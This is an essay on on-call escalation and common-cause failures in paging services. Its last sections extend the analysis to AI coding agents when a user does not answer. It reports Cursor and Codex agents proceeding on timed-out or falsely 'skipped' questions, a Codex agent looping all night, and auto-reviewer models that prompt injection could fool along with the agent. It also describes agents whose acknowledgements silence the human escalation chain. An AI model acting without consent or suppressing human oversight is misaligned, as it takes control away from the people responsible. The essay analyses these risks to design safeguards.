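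Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that an attacker could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file's location just by choosing the right filename, though they didn't count attacks that got through because of an exclusion. An online shop's own faults aren't designed to evade filters, but its software changes, and an alert that was needless last year may be important after the next release. Yang and colleagues found that engineers at Huawei had to reconfigure their filters after such updates, and that outdated filters were hard to detect.

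A team can limit the damage by sending doubtful alerts to a ticket queue instead of deleting them, and by giving each exclusion an expiry date. Keeping pages for problems that customers notice also helps. If the shop deletes its page about busy processors but keeps the one about failed payments, an overloaded processor that stops customers from paying will still trigger a page. The page may come a few minutes later than under the old rule, but the engineer will have more reason to believe it.

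## When every level fails together

The three-level example gave a 0.38% chance that nobody has answered after 15 minutes, but that figure is correct only if each responder misses the page for a separate reason. A common-cause failure is one fault that stops several levels from answering. If the paging service breaks down, the primary, secondary and tertiary responders all miss the page, and a fourth would too.

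### What a shared fault does to the odds

Let c be the chance that a common cause makes everyone unreachable when a page is due. Otherwise, the three responders behave independently, as before.

```
nobody answers by minute 15 = c + (1 − c) × 0.0038
with c = 0.05:                0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0038 = 0.0536
```

The result is 5.4%, 14 times what the independent model predicts. Adding levels shrinks only the second term, so even a hundred levels would leave the risk at 5%.

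Bayes' rule gives the chance that a common cause is at work once all three levels have been silent for 15 minutes:

```
c / (c + (1 − c) × 0.0038) = 0.05 / 0.0536 = 0.93
```

If the primary doesn't answer within five minutes, the chance of a failure affecting every level rises only from 5% to 16%, because primaries often miss pages. It reaches 60% by minute 10, when the secondary has also had five minutes to answer, and 93% by minute 15.

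The team could page a fourth person or try another way of reaching the first three. Adding a fourth person barely changes the chance that nobody has answered by minute 20, which is 5.1% with three levels and 5.0% with four. If the team instead has a separate channel, such as a phone call from a different company's system, and it gets an answer in half the cases where the usual channel is dead, the chance falls to 2.6%.

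For an hour picked at random, 5% is far too high. Pingoru's *PagerDuty Outage History* (2026) copies PagerDuty's public status notices. From the start of August to 22 October 2026, they include about two and a half hours of general delays to incoming events or notifications in the US region, or roughly one hour in 800. But pages don't come at random hours. A large cloud outage can break thousands of websites and damage the paging services too. Reddy's *When the Internet Blinked* (2025) reports that PagerDuty's traffic at least tripled on one such day, 20 October 2025. Hamilton's *Service disruption on October 20, 2025* (2025) reports that the load on incident.io's notification system rose up to 30-fold.

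If one hour in 800 is bad and brings three times the usual number of pages, about 0.4% of all pages fall in a bad hour. If it brings 30 times the usual number, the share is 3.6%. These figures probably overstate the risk, since most of the faults delayed messages rather than stopping them.

| Chance of a common cause | Nobody has answered by minute 15 | Chance that a common cause explains the silence |
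|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.8% | 51% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 73% |
| 3.6% | 4.0% | 91% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 93% |

Even in the first row, a common cause is as likely an explanation for three silent responders as bad luck.

### When the paging service breaks down

On 28 August 2025, PagerDuty had an outage of more than six hours. PagerDuty's *August 28 Kafka Outages* (2025) traces it to a new feature that recorded how customers used their access keys. PagerDuty's programs pass messages to one another through Kafka, a queueing system that uses memory to track each sender. A programming error made the new code register as a new sender for every request instead of just once, creating nearly 4.2 million extra senders an hour, 84 times the usual number.

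Engineers had enabled the feature for 1% of traffic on 21 August and 25% by the end of 27 August. At 3:53 UTC the next morning, Kafka began to fail. The first alerts pointed to a single server, so the responders suspected faulty hardware and removed that server. They recognised a software problem only when more servers ran out of memory. They then doubled the memory and restarted the servers one after another. Many programs that depended on Kafka also needed repair, and full service returned only at 10:10.

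| Effect on customers | Share affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| PagerDuty rejected events from monitoring systems | About 95% at the peak | 38 minutes |
| Events arrived late | About 14% | 160 minutes |
| Requests to create an incident failed | 18.9% | 130 minutes |
| Notifications were at least 5 minutes late | About 23% | 209 minutes |
| Users couldn't acknowledge or resolve incidents in the phone app | 6.1% | About 240 minutes |

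PagerDuty also reports that it dropped no notifications. This is consistent with the first row, because a rejected event never becomes an incident and so never produces a notification to drop. If the online shop's payments had failed during those 38 minutes, its monitoring system would probably have received an error code, and nobody at any level of its escalation policy would have heard anything unless the monitoring system resent the event.

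The faults in the last two rows can wake people needlessly. If the timeout starts when the incident opens, a notification that is five minutes late reaches the primary just as a five-minute timeout ends. If an engineer is awake but can't acknowledge the page in the app, it also escalates to the secondary unless she acknowledges it another way.

PagerDuty's own responders were misled too, because 18 of the 19 urgent pages they got concerned webhooks, the automatic messages that PagerDuty sends to customers' other software. These pages hid the more important errors in the system that accepts requests from customers. Updates also failed to appear on the public status page for about the first two hours, because the software that publishes them depended on the broken message flow. Customers therefore had no official notice that they should watch their systems by hand.

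The responders planned to look for the trigger during working hours. Meanwhile, the team that owned the new feature didn't know its code was responsible. It saw that the system was stable again and raised the feature's share of traffic to 75%. The larger memory filled up within about two hours, and a second outage began at 16:38. This time the responders knew what to do and ended most of the harm to customers in about 50 minutes. They then noticed that memory use had grown each time the feature was expanded, and switched the feature off.

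A smaller fault can disable only the backups, and a team whose primary responder answers promptly would not notice it. For 45 minutes on 10 June 2026, incidents in PagerDuty's US region were late in moving to the next level (Pingoru, *PagerDuty incident*, 2026). This happened again for 17 minutes on 14 October, while first notifications went out normally. When the later levels are cut off, a three-level policy works like a single responder, and the chance of no answer after 15 minutes rises from 0.4% to 10.6%.

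### When the phone network or the cloud fails

Even a paging service with no faults of its own can be disrupted when a company it depends on fails. The outage of 20 October 2025 began in AWS's Northern Virginia data centres. It started at 06:48 UTC and lasted more than 14 hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). InfoQ (2025) explains that the trigger was a hidden defect in the automated management of DNS, the system that converts names into network addresses. As a result, other programs could no longer find DynamoDB, a database on which many AWS services rely.

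Twilio, which sends texts and places calls for other companies' software, relied on AWS. Twilio's *Elevated Errors Affecting Multiple Products* (2025) shows that the company told customers of errors at 07:26 and declared full recovery at 23:08. Several paging services had trouble with texts and calls the same morning.

One of them was Splunk On-Call. Splunk's *We are currently investigating a problem regarding the performance of SMS* (2025) attributes the problem to the AWS outage, which had affected the company's telephone provider. In its first notice, at 08:40, Splunk asked customers to switch to app notifications and email. Texts were normal again by 16:02, but the queue of phone calls didn't clear until 20:17. In between, Splunk warned that engineers might get repeated calls about incidents they had already dealt with.

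The trouble at incident.io spread further, although the company runs its own software on Google's cloud. Its telephone provider failed at 07:20, and the notification system kept retrying each text and call for up to 30 seconds, 60 times the normal duration. The system was also handling up to 30 times the usual load, so it had as much as 1,800 times the usual work. Email, Slack messages and app notifications were late too because they shared the same workers. Hamilton, the company's chief technology officer, writes that this "shouldn't have been possible". Splunk On-Call had much the same problem in February 2021, when a telephone company's failure delayed its app notifications for over an hour (Splunk, 2021).

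A telephone company's outage can also cut off its own responders. In July 2022, the Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile, landline and internet services for about 26 hours, affecting more than 12 million customers. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for the Canadian telecommunications regulator CRTC, found that the incident staff relied on Rogers phones and internet connections to reach each other. The incident manager started a conference call after 47 minutes, but Rogers had to send SIM cards from rival networks to its remote sites before staff there could talk to colleagues. Engineers elsewhere couldn't log in to the failed equipment because the login route ran over the same network. They needed about 14 hours to find the cause.

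All the engineers on a team may use the same phone network. In July 2026, some of PagerDuty's texts and calls failed to reach users of the Indian operator Reliance Jio. According to Pingoru, delivery had improved after two days, but PagerDuty kept its notice about the problem open for more than seven. A team in one Indian city could easily have had its primary, secondary and tertiary responders all on Jio.

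### Alerts that go nowhere or to the wrong person

On 10 April 2026, the fault lay between the monitoring system and the paging service. Datadog's *Notifications to Pagerduty, VictorOps, Slack, Webhook, Microsoft Teams and OpsGenie* (2026) reports that for 56 minutes, from 9:42 to 10:38 Eastern time, customers' monitoring rules ran normally but their notifications were late or didn't arrive. Having both PagerDuty and Opsgenie wouldn't have helped a customer, since Datadog couldn't reach either one.

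Datadog later delivered most of the delayed messages, but not the PagerDuty pages, which it considered "no longer actionable". This spared many engineers a call about a fault that had already cleared. But if a fault began at 9:45 and lasted into the afternoon, Datadog never delivered the first page about it. Datadog posted its first public notice at 10:54, more than an hour after the trouble began.

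Spike, a small paging company, reported two faults in 2025 that disturbed the order of its customers' pages. Spike's *Postmortem of escalations triggering out of order* (2025) concerns policies with more than four steps. The software was supposed to schedule only the next step after each notification. If step 3 contained two notifications, each of them scheduled a step:

| Step | Planned time | Actual time |
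|---|---|---|
| 3, with two notifications | 9:00 | 9:00 |
| 4 | 9:05 | 9:05 |
| 5 | 9:15 | 9:05 |

The first notification scheduled step 4 for 9:05. The second scheduled step 5 for 9:05 too, because it counted from the same starting time. The people at step 4 therefore didn't get the ten minutes they should have had to respond before step 5 was notified, although no notifications were lost. Spike learned of the fault from a customer on 26 June and at first couldn't reproduce it.

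The December fault was more dangerous because it hid who was on duty. Spike's old software started some weekly rotations several days too early, for example on 16 June instead of 20 June. The customer's calendar used the same faulty calculation, so it matched the pages and nobody noticed for months. A later release corrected the calculation, and the calendar changed immediately, but the paging queue kept running the shift it had already calculated. The calendar then showed one person on call while another got the pages (Damanpreet, 2025, *Postmortem of On-Call System Discrepancy*).

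The person on the calendar was ready with a laptop, but the calls went to someone else, who might have been at the cinema. If the second and third levels use the same kind of rotation as the first, the same bug can put the wrong person at all three levels. Spike reset one customer's schedule and considered the problem solved, but realised the fault was general when a second customer reported it.

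### People who are all absent or busy

Sometimes every page reaches someone, but the people paged still can't help. Hamilton writes that in the 24 hours after the AWS outage began, 14,000 people spent a total of 12,500 hours responding to incidents through incident.io alone. An engineer from a related team is a good backup when one system fails, but in a cloud outage that engineer is probably repairing their own system.

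A shared last level, such as PostHog's company-wide engineer, has the same weakness. If a cloud outage hits ten teams at once, that engineer may be the backup for all ten and have to choose which to help first.

Phone settings can also make a whole team unreachable. PostHog warns its engineers that a phone's Do Not Disturb, Sleep or Focus mode blocks pages by default, and that installing the paging app doesn't change this. If three colleagues keep the default settings and use sleep mode, none of them will be reachable at 3 a.m. The independent model doesn't account for this shared cause.

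### Channels that don't share a fault

Splunk advised its customers to set up texts, calls, app notifications and WhatsApp to avoid a single point of failure. This helps if only the telephone provider fails. The AWS outage disrupted texts, calls and WhatsApp messages at the paging company FireHydrant, but app notifications kept working, according to its *Service Status Update* (2025).

Emails, texts and calls from one service still share its queues, though. xMatters' *Issue Discovered* (2025) describes a network problem in August 2025 that delayed or lost all three at another paging company. Its engineers recovered by sending the traffic through a queue in a different region. After its own outage, incident.io gave each telephone provider and each type of message separate workers, so a slow provider can no longer delay the others.

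Using several telephone providers protects against the failure of one, if the switch between them works. Reddy, who writes for PagerDuty, says that the company's calls, texts and app notifications stayed stable on 20 October because its engineers moved traffic away from the failing providers, country by country. This is PagerDuty's own account of a day when its system worked well. FireHydrant listed PagerDuty among the services with errors that day, but those errors were in the connection between the two companies' software, which can fail while phone calls still get through.

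ilert, a German paging company, also had a second provider, and its software should have switched automatically. For a small group of customers it didn't. ilert's *Incoming Call Routing is not working due to a Twilio outage* (2025) explains that messages stayed in the main provider's queue for up to two and a half hours. The software was waiting for an error before it tried the other provider, and a queued message isn't an error. A better rule would send the message through the second provider if the first hasn't confirmed delivery within, say, a minute. Some people would then get the same text twice, which is a small nuisance by comparison.

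To judge whether a second channel is independent, a team has to trace both routes from the fault to the engineer. A second paging service wouldn't have helped Datadog's customers in April, but a cheap outside check of the shop's website that phones the engineer directly would have, and it would also have worked during PagerDuty's August outage. It would not have reached Rogers staff whose only phone was on the Rogers network. Rogers has since given its incident and crisis teams backup connections from other operators.

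### An alarm that sounds when signals stop

A heartbeat is a regular signal that shows a system is still working. A separate, outside service has to watch for it and raise the alarm if it stops. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* describes the usual heartbeat for Prometheus, a popular monitoring program, as an alert that is always active and travels the same route as real ones. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* shows that the alert's rule tests a constant number, so its condition is always true.

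Suppose the online shop uses Datadog, sends one heartbeat a minute through it, and gets an alarm after three missed heartbeats. The alarm would have sounded at about 9:45 on 10 April, over an hour before Datadog's first public notice.

The alarm needs to reach someone without passing through the paging service, for example by a separate phone call. It is commonly sent through PagerDuty, which is fine for detecting a broken monitoring system, but during the August outage PagerDuty might have rejected the alarm along with 95% of other events.

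Grafana Labs' *How we use metamonitoring Prometheus servers to monitor all other Prometheus servers* (2021) goes further and describes a few extra servers, in different parts of the world, that monitor one another and all the company's other monitoring servers. A heartbeat protects the route that their alerts take. Reddy recommends a similar separation. When the AWS outage damaged the outside tools that PagerDuty's engineers used to monitor its systems, they relied on dashboards they ran themselves in another region.

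Heartbeats detect a total stop well but often miss partial faults. If 23% of notifications are late, most heartbeats still arrive on time. A heartbeat that ends at a computer also doesn't test whether an engineer's phone rings.

### Test pages and coverage checks

A test page checks the last part of the route. PostHog, for example, tells its engineers to put their phone in sleep mode and ask a colleague to page them. In GOV.UK's weekly drill, described in *PagerDuty*, each person passes the page on by hand, so the drill doesn't test automatic escalation after a timeout, the function that failed in June 2026.

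Even a drill that waits for each timeout would usually miss such a short fault. A 45-minute failure has less than a 1 in 200 chance of coinciding with a weekly test, and about a 3% chance with a daily one. Tests are much better at finding lasting faults, such as wrong phone settings or Spike's misordered steps, though a test that used only a simple two-step policy would never have found Spike's bug. Spike planned to trigger test incidents every day in a variety of policies, compare each step's actual and planned times, and page its own engineers if a step came out of order.

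A coverage check looks for hours with nobody on duty. PostHog keeps most of its schedules in a file, and a program checks every proposed change. If a team's emergency schedule doesn't cover all 24 hours, the program rejects the change and reports the first uncovered minute. This catches the gap when somebody creates it, rather than weeks later when an alert goes unanswered.

A schedule can pass this check even if everyone in the night group is away, because PostHog's engineers enter holidays separately, on the paging service's website. The check also doesn't cover the company-wide schedule, which changes too often to be kept in the file. In December, the schedules of Spike's customers would have passed any such check, because they showed somebody on duty at all times. Detecting that fault requires sending a test page and seeing whose phone rings.

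A team can add a few checks that no program performs. They can ask whether the primary and secondary responders use the same phone network, whether both will be on the same flight to the company conference, and whether the tertiary responder knows they have that role.

### An action for the end of the chain

Some organisations specify what happens when the normal levels fail. PostHog's default policy pages the company-wide engineer for 30 minutes and then adds a last-resort group. At dxw, an engineer who gets no answer from the second line can escalate to the head of platform engineering. *GOV.UK Technical On-Call Support* says GOV.UK's last responder can also decide how serious the problem is.

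These steps help if people have missed their pages. If the paging service has failed, the escalation policy may stop before its last step or never start. Something outside the service has to start the final action, such as a separate program that checks every few minutes for faults nobody has acknowledged and phones a fixed list of people.

The final action can also be automatic. If the shop's payments began to fail just after a release and nobody has acknowledged the page by minute 15, a program could restore the previous version. This wouldn't fix a fault at the payment company, and it could cause harm if the old version can't read data the new one has written, so the shop should allow automatic restores only for releases it knows it can undo.

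An automatic repair can depend on the system that has failed. Within ten minutes of the first page on 20 October, incident.io's engineers had written a fix that would have stopped the failing texts and calls from clogging the queue. Installing it normally takes three minutes, but the installation software first had to contact a library of standard components that the company Docker hosted on AWS. The engineers tried several workarounds but had to wait more than two hours, until 09:45, for the library to recover. A tool for limiting traffic in an emergency also failed, because a recent change had restricted it to the ten busiest customers. A drill that cut the company off from AWS and required a real installation would have revealed both problems.

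IsDown's *Outage in incident.io* (2025) records that after message delivery resumed, incident.io sent each affected escalation policy one notice with a link to the escalations that had expired. This is a sensible last step for any paging service, because somebody can then check every unanswered fault without taking a separate call about each one.

If nobody chooses a final action, the software still does something. FireHydrant used an outside service to switch features of its product on and off. When that service became unreachable on the evening of 20 October, every switch it controlled went to "off", including the one for paging people by hand. Automatic pages continued, but for 74 minutes engineers couldn't page colleagues by hand through FireHydrant. The company has since begun to set a safe default for each switch.

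## What AI agents do now when a request goes unanswered

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing code. Partway through, it may need something from a person who is away. Like an escalation policy, the agent's software then needs a rule for what to do when nobody answers. Three coding agents have had well-documented trouble with that rule: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and the agent built into the code editor Cursor.

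### Questions and permissions

Suppose the online shop asks an agent to tidy up its checkout code. The agent plans to rename a confusingly named function and asks whether the old name must keep working. This is a clarifying question, because the agent may do the work without an answer, and a wrong guess means redoing some of it. Later, the agent asks to delete an old table of customer orders. This is a request for permission, because the agent shouldn't delete the table unless somebody agrees.

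The products handle permission requests and questions separately. In Codex, an approval policy determines when the agent asks for permission. The main options in OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample configuration file from the Chinese edition of its documentation, have the agent ask before everything except commands known to be safe, ask when the model decides to (the default), or never ask. Questions go through a separate tool that lets the model offer a list of answers.

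People also use questions to grant permission. "Should I delete the old table or keep it?" looks like a clarifying question, but anyone who picks "delete" has approved the deletion. The maintainer of Claude Code's question tool, who gives his name as Thariq, wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that he hadn't really meant it as a safety gate, but that some users had come to treat it as one. A rule that lets the agent carry on after a minute of silence is a small nuisance when the question is about a function's name, but it could be a disaster when the question is whether to delete a table.

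### Five responses to silence

If nobody answers the request about the old table, the agent's software can do one of five things:

| Response | What happens at the shop |
|---|---|
| Wait | The table stays, and the job may stand still until morning |
| Refuse | The agent treats silence as a no and works around the table |
| Proceed on its own judgement | The agent picks an answer, which may be to delete |
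| Ask another person | A colleague who is awake gets the request |
| Ask another model | A second AI system approves or rejects the deletion |

Waiting is the cautious choice, but the agent has to stop sending messages while it waits. In *Codex fail into looping for whole night with a goal*, a user describes how Codex asked at 3 a.m. for authorisation to do minor work that wasn't in the plan. Nobody answered, and it kept sending four or five messages a minute until 9 a.m., which used up the allowance on a $200 subscription. At that rate it would have sent between 1,400 and 1,800 messages. A paging service would have stopped after a set number of attempts and tried someone else.

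### Claude Code's 60-second timer

A release of Claude Code in early July 2026 made the agent continue without an answer if the user didn't respond to a multiple-choice question within 60 seconds.

Thariq explained that users had complained about long jobs stopping unexpectedly for questions. One person who replied to him had left the agent on a project that should have run for hours, and came back to find that it had asked a question near the beginning and done nothing since. People at Anthropic had liked the change, but Thariq conceded that it should have been opt-in and listed in the changelog. Many people who replied were angrier about the lack of notice than about the timer.

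Anthropic reversed the default in version 2.1.200. According to the release notes, question dialogs no longer continue by themselves unless the user opts in to a timeout. Tsukuboshi (2026) reports in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* that the setting is "never" by default and that users can change it to a duration such as 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes. Tsukuboshi also reports that Claude Code reads the setting only from a user's personal settings, so a team can't impose a timer on its members through a project's shared files.

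According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026), if the user has switched the timer on and it runs out, the agent gets whichever option is selected at that moment, or no selection if the user hasn't chosen anything. It doesn't get the option that the model marked "Recommended". If the user had moved to "delete the table" while thinking it over and then stepped away, the agent would take that as the answer.

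Like a timer, a stray click can answer for the user. Other people in the same discussion complained that when they clicked the terminal window to bring it to the front, Claude Code treated the click as selecting an option.

### Cursor's false skips

In Cursor, the agent went ahead without an answer because of a bug. In February 2026, a user reported in *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code* that the agent had carried on after its questions expired. Cursor's staff replied that they knew about the problem.

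The best evidence is *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string* (DevinBaillie, 2026), an April report by a Cursor user who had left the agent running overnight. The agent asked four questions and about 44 seconds later received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have", though nobody had touched the computer. Cursor sends the same text when a user presses Skip, so the agent could not tell a deliberate skip from no response.

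To find the cause, DevinBaillie had the agent ask questions in four formats, twice each, over about 15 hours, and answered none of them. All eight questions ended in a false skip. The table gives the delays in hours, minutes and seconds.

| Questions in the dialog | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Four, with one choice each | 2:35:29 | 1:39:09 |
| Two, with one choice each | 0:18:28 | 2:19:49 |
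| One, with a long text | 0:20:30 | 2:19:06 |
| Four, with several choices allowed | 3:17:24 | 2:03:24 |

The same two questions were skipped after 18 minutes in one run and after 2 hours 20 minutes in the other, so neither the format nor a fixed timer could explain the delays. A sleeping computer couldn't explain them either, because two of the skips arrived while DevinBaillie was using the machine. At least one other skip arrived while the user was typing an answer. The dialog stayed on the screen, but the answer never reached the agent.

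This was one person's test on one Windows computer, but Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and explained it. While a question is open, the program on the user's computer waits for an answer over a network connection, and connections that carry no traffic for a long time tend to get cut off. The program checked for a broken connection when the agent asked to run a command or edit a file, but not when it asked a question. If the connection broke, the pending question ended with an empty result, which Cursor translated into the text for a skip. This matters because people also use questions to approve deletions.

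A paging service with the same bug would record an acknowledgement whenever a responder's phone lost its signal, so it would never page the backup responder about the fault.

Until Cursor fixed the bug, DevinBaillie had the agent note the time before and after each question, disregard any skip, ask again in an ordinary message and then stop working. Another user in the thread woke a computer from sleep and found the questionnaire still open, although the agent had already changed the files. When the user answered it, the agent appeared to keep running but had nothing left to do.

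In June, Cursor's staff told the user who had posted *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that recent versions no longer skipped questions automatically. The user tested three cases: touching nothing, typing part of an answer, and selecting an option without pressing Continue. In all three, the agent still received a false report that the user had skipped the question. Staff later announced in the April thread that, from version 3.10, the agent keeps waiting and the question stays open even if the connection drops.

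DevinBaillie had asked for a separate message indicating that time had run out. Cursor decided against it and instead removed the false skip, which is enough to stop the agent from acting on an answer nobody gave. But an agent that never learns its user is away has no reason to try anyone else.

Cursor still uses a short timer when an agent asks to switch modes, for example into Plan mode, where it plans before changing any code. In *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a thread about version 3.14.7, staff explained that such a request expires after 15 seconds. That is a quarter of PagerDuty's shortest escalation timeout. If the user is looking at another window when the request expires, Cursor tells the agent that the user rejected the switch.

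Treating silence as refusal can remove a precaution here, even though it seems safe. If a user asks for a plan and then checks their email for 20 seconds, the agent acts as if they had turned the plan down.

Hidden timers also affect people who are at their desks. In *askTool timeout should be disableable*, a user describes feeling anxious and rushing through the model's explanation because the questions could disappear at any moment and nothing showed how much time was left.

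### Codex lets the model set the deadline

Codex's question tool has an optional field, autoResolutionMs, that specifies an interval in milliseconds. According to the summary of OpenAI's documentation in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* (Mercer, 2026), if the field is present, the program that displays the question may resolve it after that interval. The guide covers questions asked in Codex's own Plan mode, where users saw a 60-second countdown and then an answer they hadn't given. Mercer is a pen name at Aident, a company that sells connections between agents and other software.

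The model fills in this field when it writes the question, so it also decides whether there is a deadline. OpenClaw, a framework for running agents, instead gives some requests a fixed limit of 15.5 minutes, including ten minutes for a person to approve, which nothing the model writes can change.

According to Mercer, users were still asking OpenAI on 31 July 2026 for a setting to turn the timer off. One person who replied to Thariq wrote that OpenAI had refused to add one, and that some customers had built their own versions of Codex with the option, which they could do because much of its code is public. The approval and display settings in OpenAI's sample configuration from September don't include such a setting, although the file covers only the main settings.

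Users had workarounds. The simplest is a standing instruction that tells the model never to set a deadline. Mercer reports that this works for some people and not for others, since a model can fail to follow an instruction. A more reliable method uses a hook, a small program that Codex runs before it calls a tool. The hook deletes the deadline field and leaves the rest of the question unchanged. To test the hook, the guide suggests having Codex ask a harmless question and leaving it unanswered for 75 seconds. Disabling the question tool also removes the timer, but the agent may then guess instead of asking.

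In September 2026, test versions of Codex had a second question tool that doesn't interrupt the work, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.3 & alpha.4* (2026). The agent sends its questions, immediately gets back a result meaning "accepted", and continues with work that doesn't depend on the answers. When the user replies, the answers reach the agent in a later turn. Vaughan, who writes an independent blog about Codex, recommends the older, blocking tool for anything the next step depends on, such as confirming a destructive operation.

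At the shop, the agent could ask about the function's old name at 3 a.m., work on the rest of the checkout code overnight, and finish the renaming in the morning once someone answers. This recovers most of the time that Claude Code's timer was meant to save, without guessing. It doesn't help when every later step depends on the answer.

The "accepted" result means only that Codex has taken the question, not that anyone has read it. Codex can also run without a screen, for instance as part of an automated test, where there may be nobody to read a question and the question tool may be missing. Daniel Vaughan's *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to correct its instructions to one model so that it wouldn't try to send questions that nobody would see.

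The same article says the new questions appear collapsed, with a countdown that disappears when the user opens the question or starts typing. Users therefore no longer lose an answer halfway through typing it, but the countdown still runs if they are asleep. A user can also skip a question, in which case the agent gets no reply, so a skip in Codex looks the same as silence. This is less harmful than Cursor's mistake of treating silence as a skip, because nothing tells the Codex agent that a person has agreed to let it continue.

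### Naming a backup, or naming a default

All of these timers and dialogs involve a single user. OpenAI's sample configuration has a setting for who reviews permission requests, but it offers only the user or an automatic reviewer, with no option for a colleague.

This is partly because of how people use coding agents. One person starts the job on their own computer and is often the only one who knows what it is for. An agent that works for a whole organisation can turn to more people, and some designs have it do so. AWS's guidance provides for a secondary reviewer as well as a safe fallback. A system for care homes reassigns an alert to the next-ranked nurse if the first doesn't acknowledge it, much as a paging service would.

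The ranking works because any nurse on the ward can go to the resident's room. A request from the shop's agent is harder to pass on, because the next person would need to know what the old table contains and have the authority to let an agent delete it.

The CHAP proposal instead has each question include a default that applies if nobody answers. At the shop, the question about the old name might come with the default "keep it working", and the question about the table with "don't delete". Nobody else has to wake up, and a person who reads the question knows what will happen if they ignore it. With Claude Code's timer, by contrast, the outcome depended on where the user had left the selection.

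Users can write such defaults themselves. Mercer suggests telling Codex to take the narrowest option on harmless research choices if the user is unavailable, but to stop and wait before deleting anything, spending money, messaging outsiders or changing permissions. For automated runs, Daniel Vaughan suggests having the agent choose the most conservative interpretation and leave a note in the code for somebody to check later. One person who answered Thariq tells the agent about the evening's plans, such as making dinner and being away for two hours, and finds that this usually works.

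The quality of a default depends on the judgement of whoever writes it. If the model writes it, an agent biased towards finishing the job could choose "proceed" when the default should be "stop". Rules written by the user avoid that problem, but the user has to foresee the kinds of question that will come up. Whether an organisation should prefer a second person or a default depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

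### A second model as the approver

OpenAI has gone furthest in replacing the human approver. In a post of 30 April 2026, it describes Auto-review, in which a separate agent decides on requests that would otherwise go to the user. By then, Auto-review accounted for most of the company's own use of the Codex desktop app.

The system starts from a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can work without asking anyone. Only actions that reach outside it need approval. OpenAI illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from its own use:

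| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no approval needed | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The automatic reviewer reduces the number of requests a person must answer from 720 to three. If one user in ten never answered, as with the responders in the earlier paging example, 72 requests would go unanswered without the reviewer and fewer than one with it. Automated review therefore handles unanswered requests mainly by asking people much less often, but the three remaining requests still go to one user, who may be asleep.

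Fewer requests should also keep people more alert. The reviewer approved 99% of what it saw, and a person who clicked "yes" 713 times in 720 would soon do so without reading.

But the figures give only the reviewer's approval rate. The reviewer's value depends on how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes and how many of those mistakes a tired person would have caught, and the figures include neither number.

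An automatic reviewer can also fail together with the agent it checks. Attackers sometimes hide instructions for AI systems in web pages or files, which is called prompt injection. If the agent and its reviewer read the same text and have similar weaknesses, one hidden instruction could work on both. A user in the discussion with Thariq raised this objection to the comparable feature in Claude Code, where a classifier decides what the agent may do. Another user had seen the classifier approve questionable actions and block harmless ones. These are anecdotes, but the first user's objection is the familiar one that two responders on the same phone network can become unreachable together.

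Software can approve an action without reviewing it. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.183*, a copy of Anthropic's release notes, lists a fix for one such case. Claude Code had been treating messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as if the user had typed them, so in its automatic mode such a message could approve an action that was waiting for a decision. Since the fix, Claude Code labels these messages as notifications, and they can't approve anything.

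### Agents on the duty roster

Agents can also receive requests. PagerDuty's agent investigates alongside the people in an escalation policy and doesn't replace any level of the policy.

Paging the agent and the engineer at the same time adds no delay. If a team instead made the agent its first level with a two-minute timeout, every fault that the agent couldn't handle would reach a person two minutes later than before. That is a lot for a service allowed 13 minutes of downtime a quarter. When both are paged at once, the agent can use those two minutes to read error logs while the engineer gets ready to work.

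Letting an agent's acknowledgement stop the escalation chain would be much riskier, and Microsoft's agent could do this within seconds of an alert. If an agent had acknowledged the shop's first page at 3:02, the service would not have sent the text message that woke the engineer two minutes later, or alerted anyone after her in the escalation policy.

Letting an agent acknowledge a page is fine if it repairs the fault or quickly reports that it can't. Suppose that in 5% of incidents it does neither, because it gets stuck or wrongly concludes that nothing is wrong. Nobody is then working on those incidents, whereas three people who miss pages independently leave only 0.4% unanswered after 15 minutes. The agent's acknowledgement would act as a common-cause failure, a single event that defeats all the backups at once.

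Making acknowledgements expire would do little here, because the agent could acknowledge each new page within seconds too. Meanwhile, the team's average time to acknowledge would drop to a few seconds, which would make its statistics look better.

A paging service could avoid this by recording the agent's response separately and letting only a person's acknowledgement stop the escalation. If a team wants its engineers to sleep through faults that the agent can repair, the service could cancel the remaining pages once monitoring of the shop's systems shows that payments are working again, without relying on the agent's own assessment.

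An agent on call will also have requests of its own. At 3:05 it might work out that the new release caused the problem and ask for permission to restore the old version. If the pages are still going out, an engineer will soon be awake to answer. If the agent has stopped the pages by acknowledging them, it will be waiting for permission from people who are no longer being paged.

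## Should an agent ask someone else or fall back on a default?

When nobody answers an agent's request, its software can re-route the request to another person with the authority to decide, or take a default action (proceed, refuse or keep waiting). The case for re-routing depends on five premises: silence isn't consent, the agent can reach somebody else, that person has the authority and knowledge to decide, waiting for them does less harm than a wrong default, and the extra requests don't make people's answers worse. Each premise is true of only some requests.

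### Silence is not consent

Microsoft's *Approval Workflows*, a tutorial for software that controls agents, gives a reviewer 300 seconds to approve or deny a bank transfer. If nobody responds, the software denies it. Developers can make the software approve instead, but Microsoft expects this to be rare, since an unimportant action wouldn't have needed a reviewer. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for such software, also recommends denial when an approval request times out. It forbids the software from allowing an action on a timeout if the software had put that action on hold while waiting for more information.

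Users often tell an agent to use its own judgement, though. If someone writes "I'm out until six, decide the small things yourself", an agent that asks three colleagues about a function's name is ignoring the instruction. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, includes guidance to avoid unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks and never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

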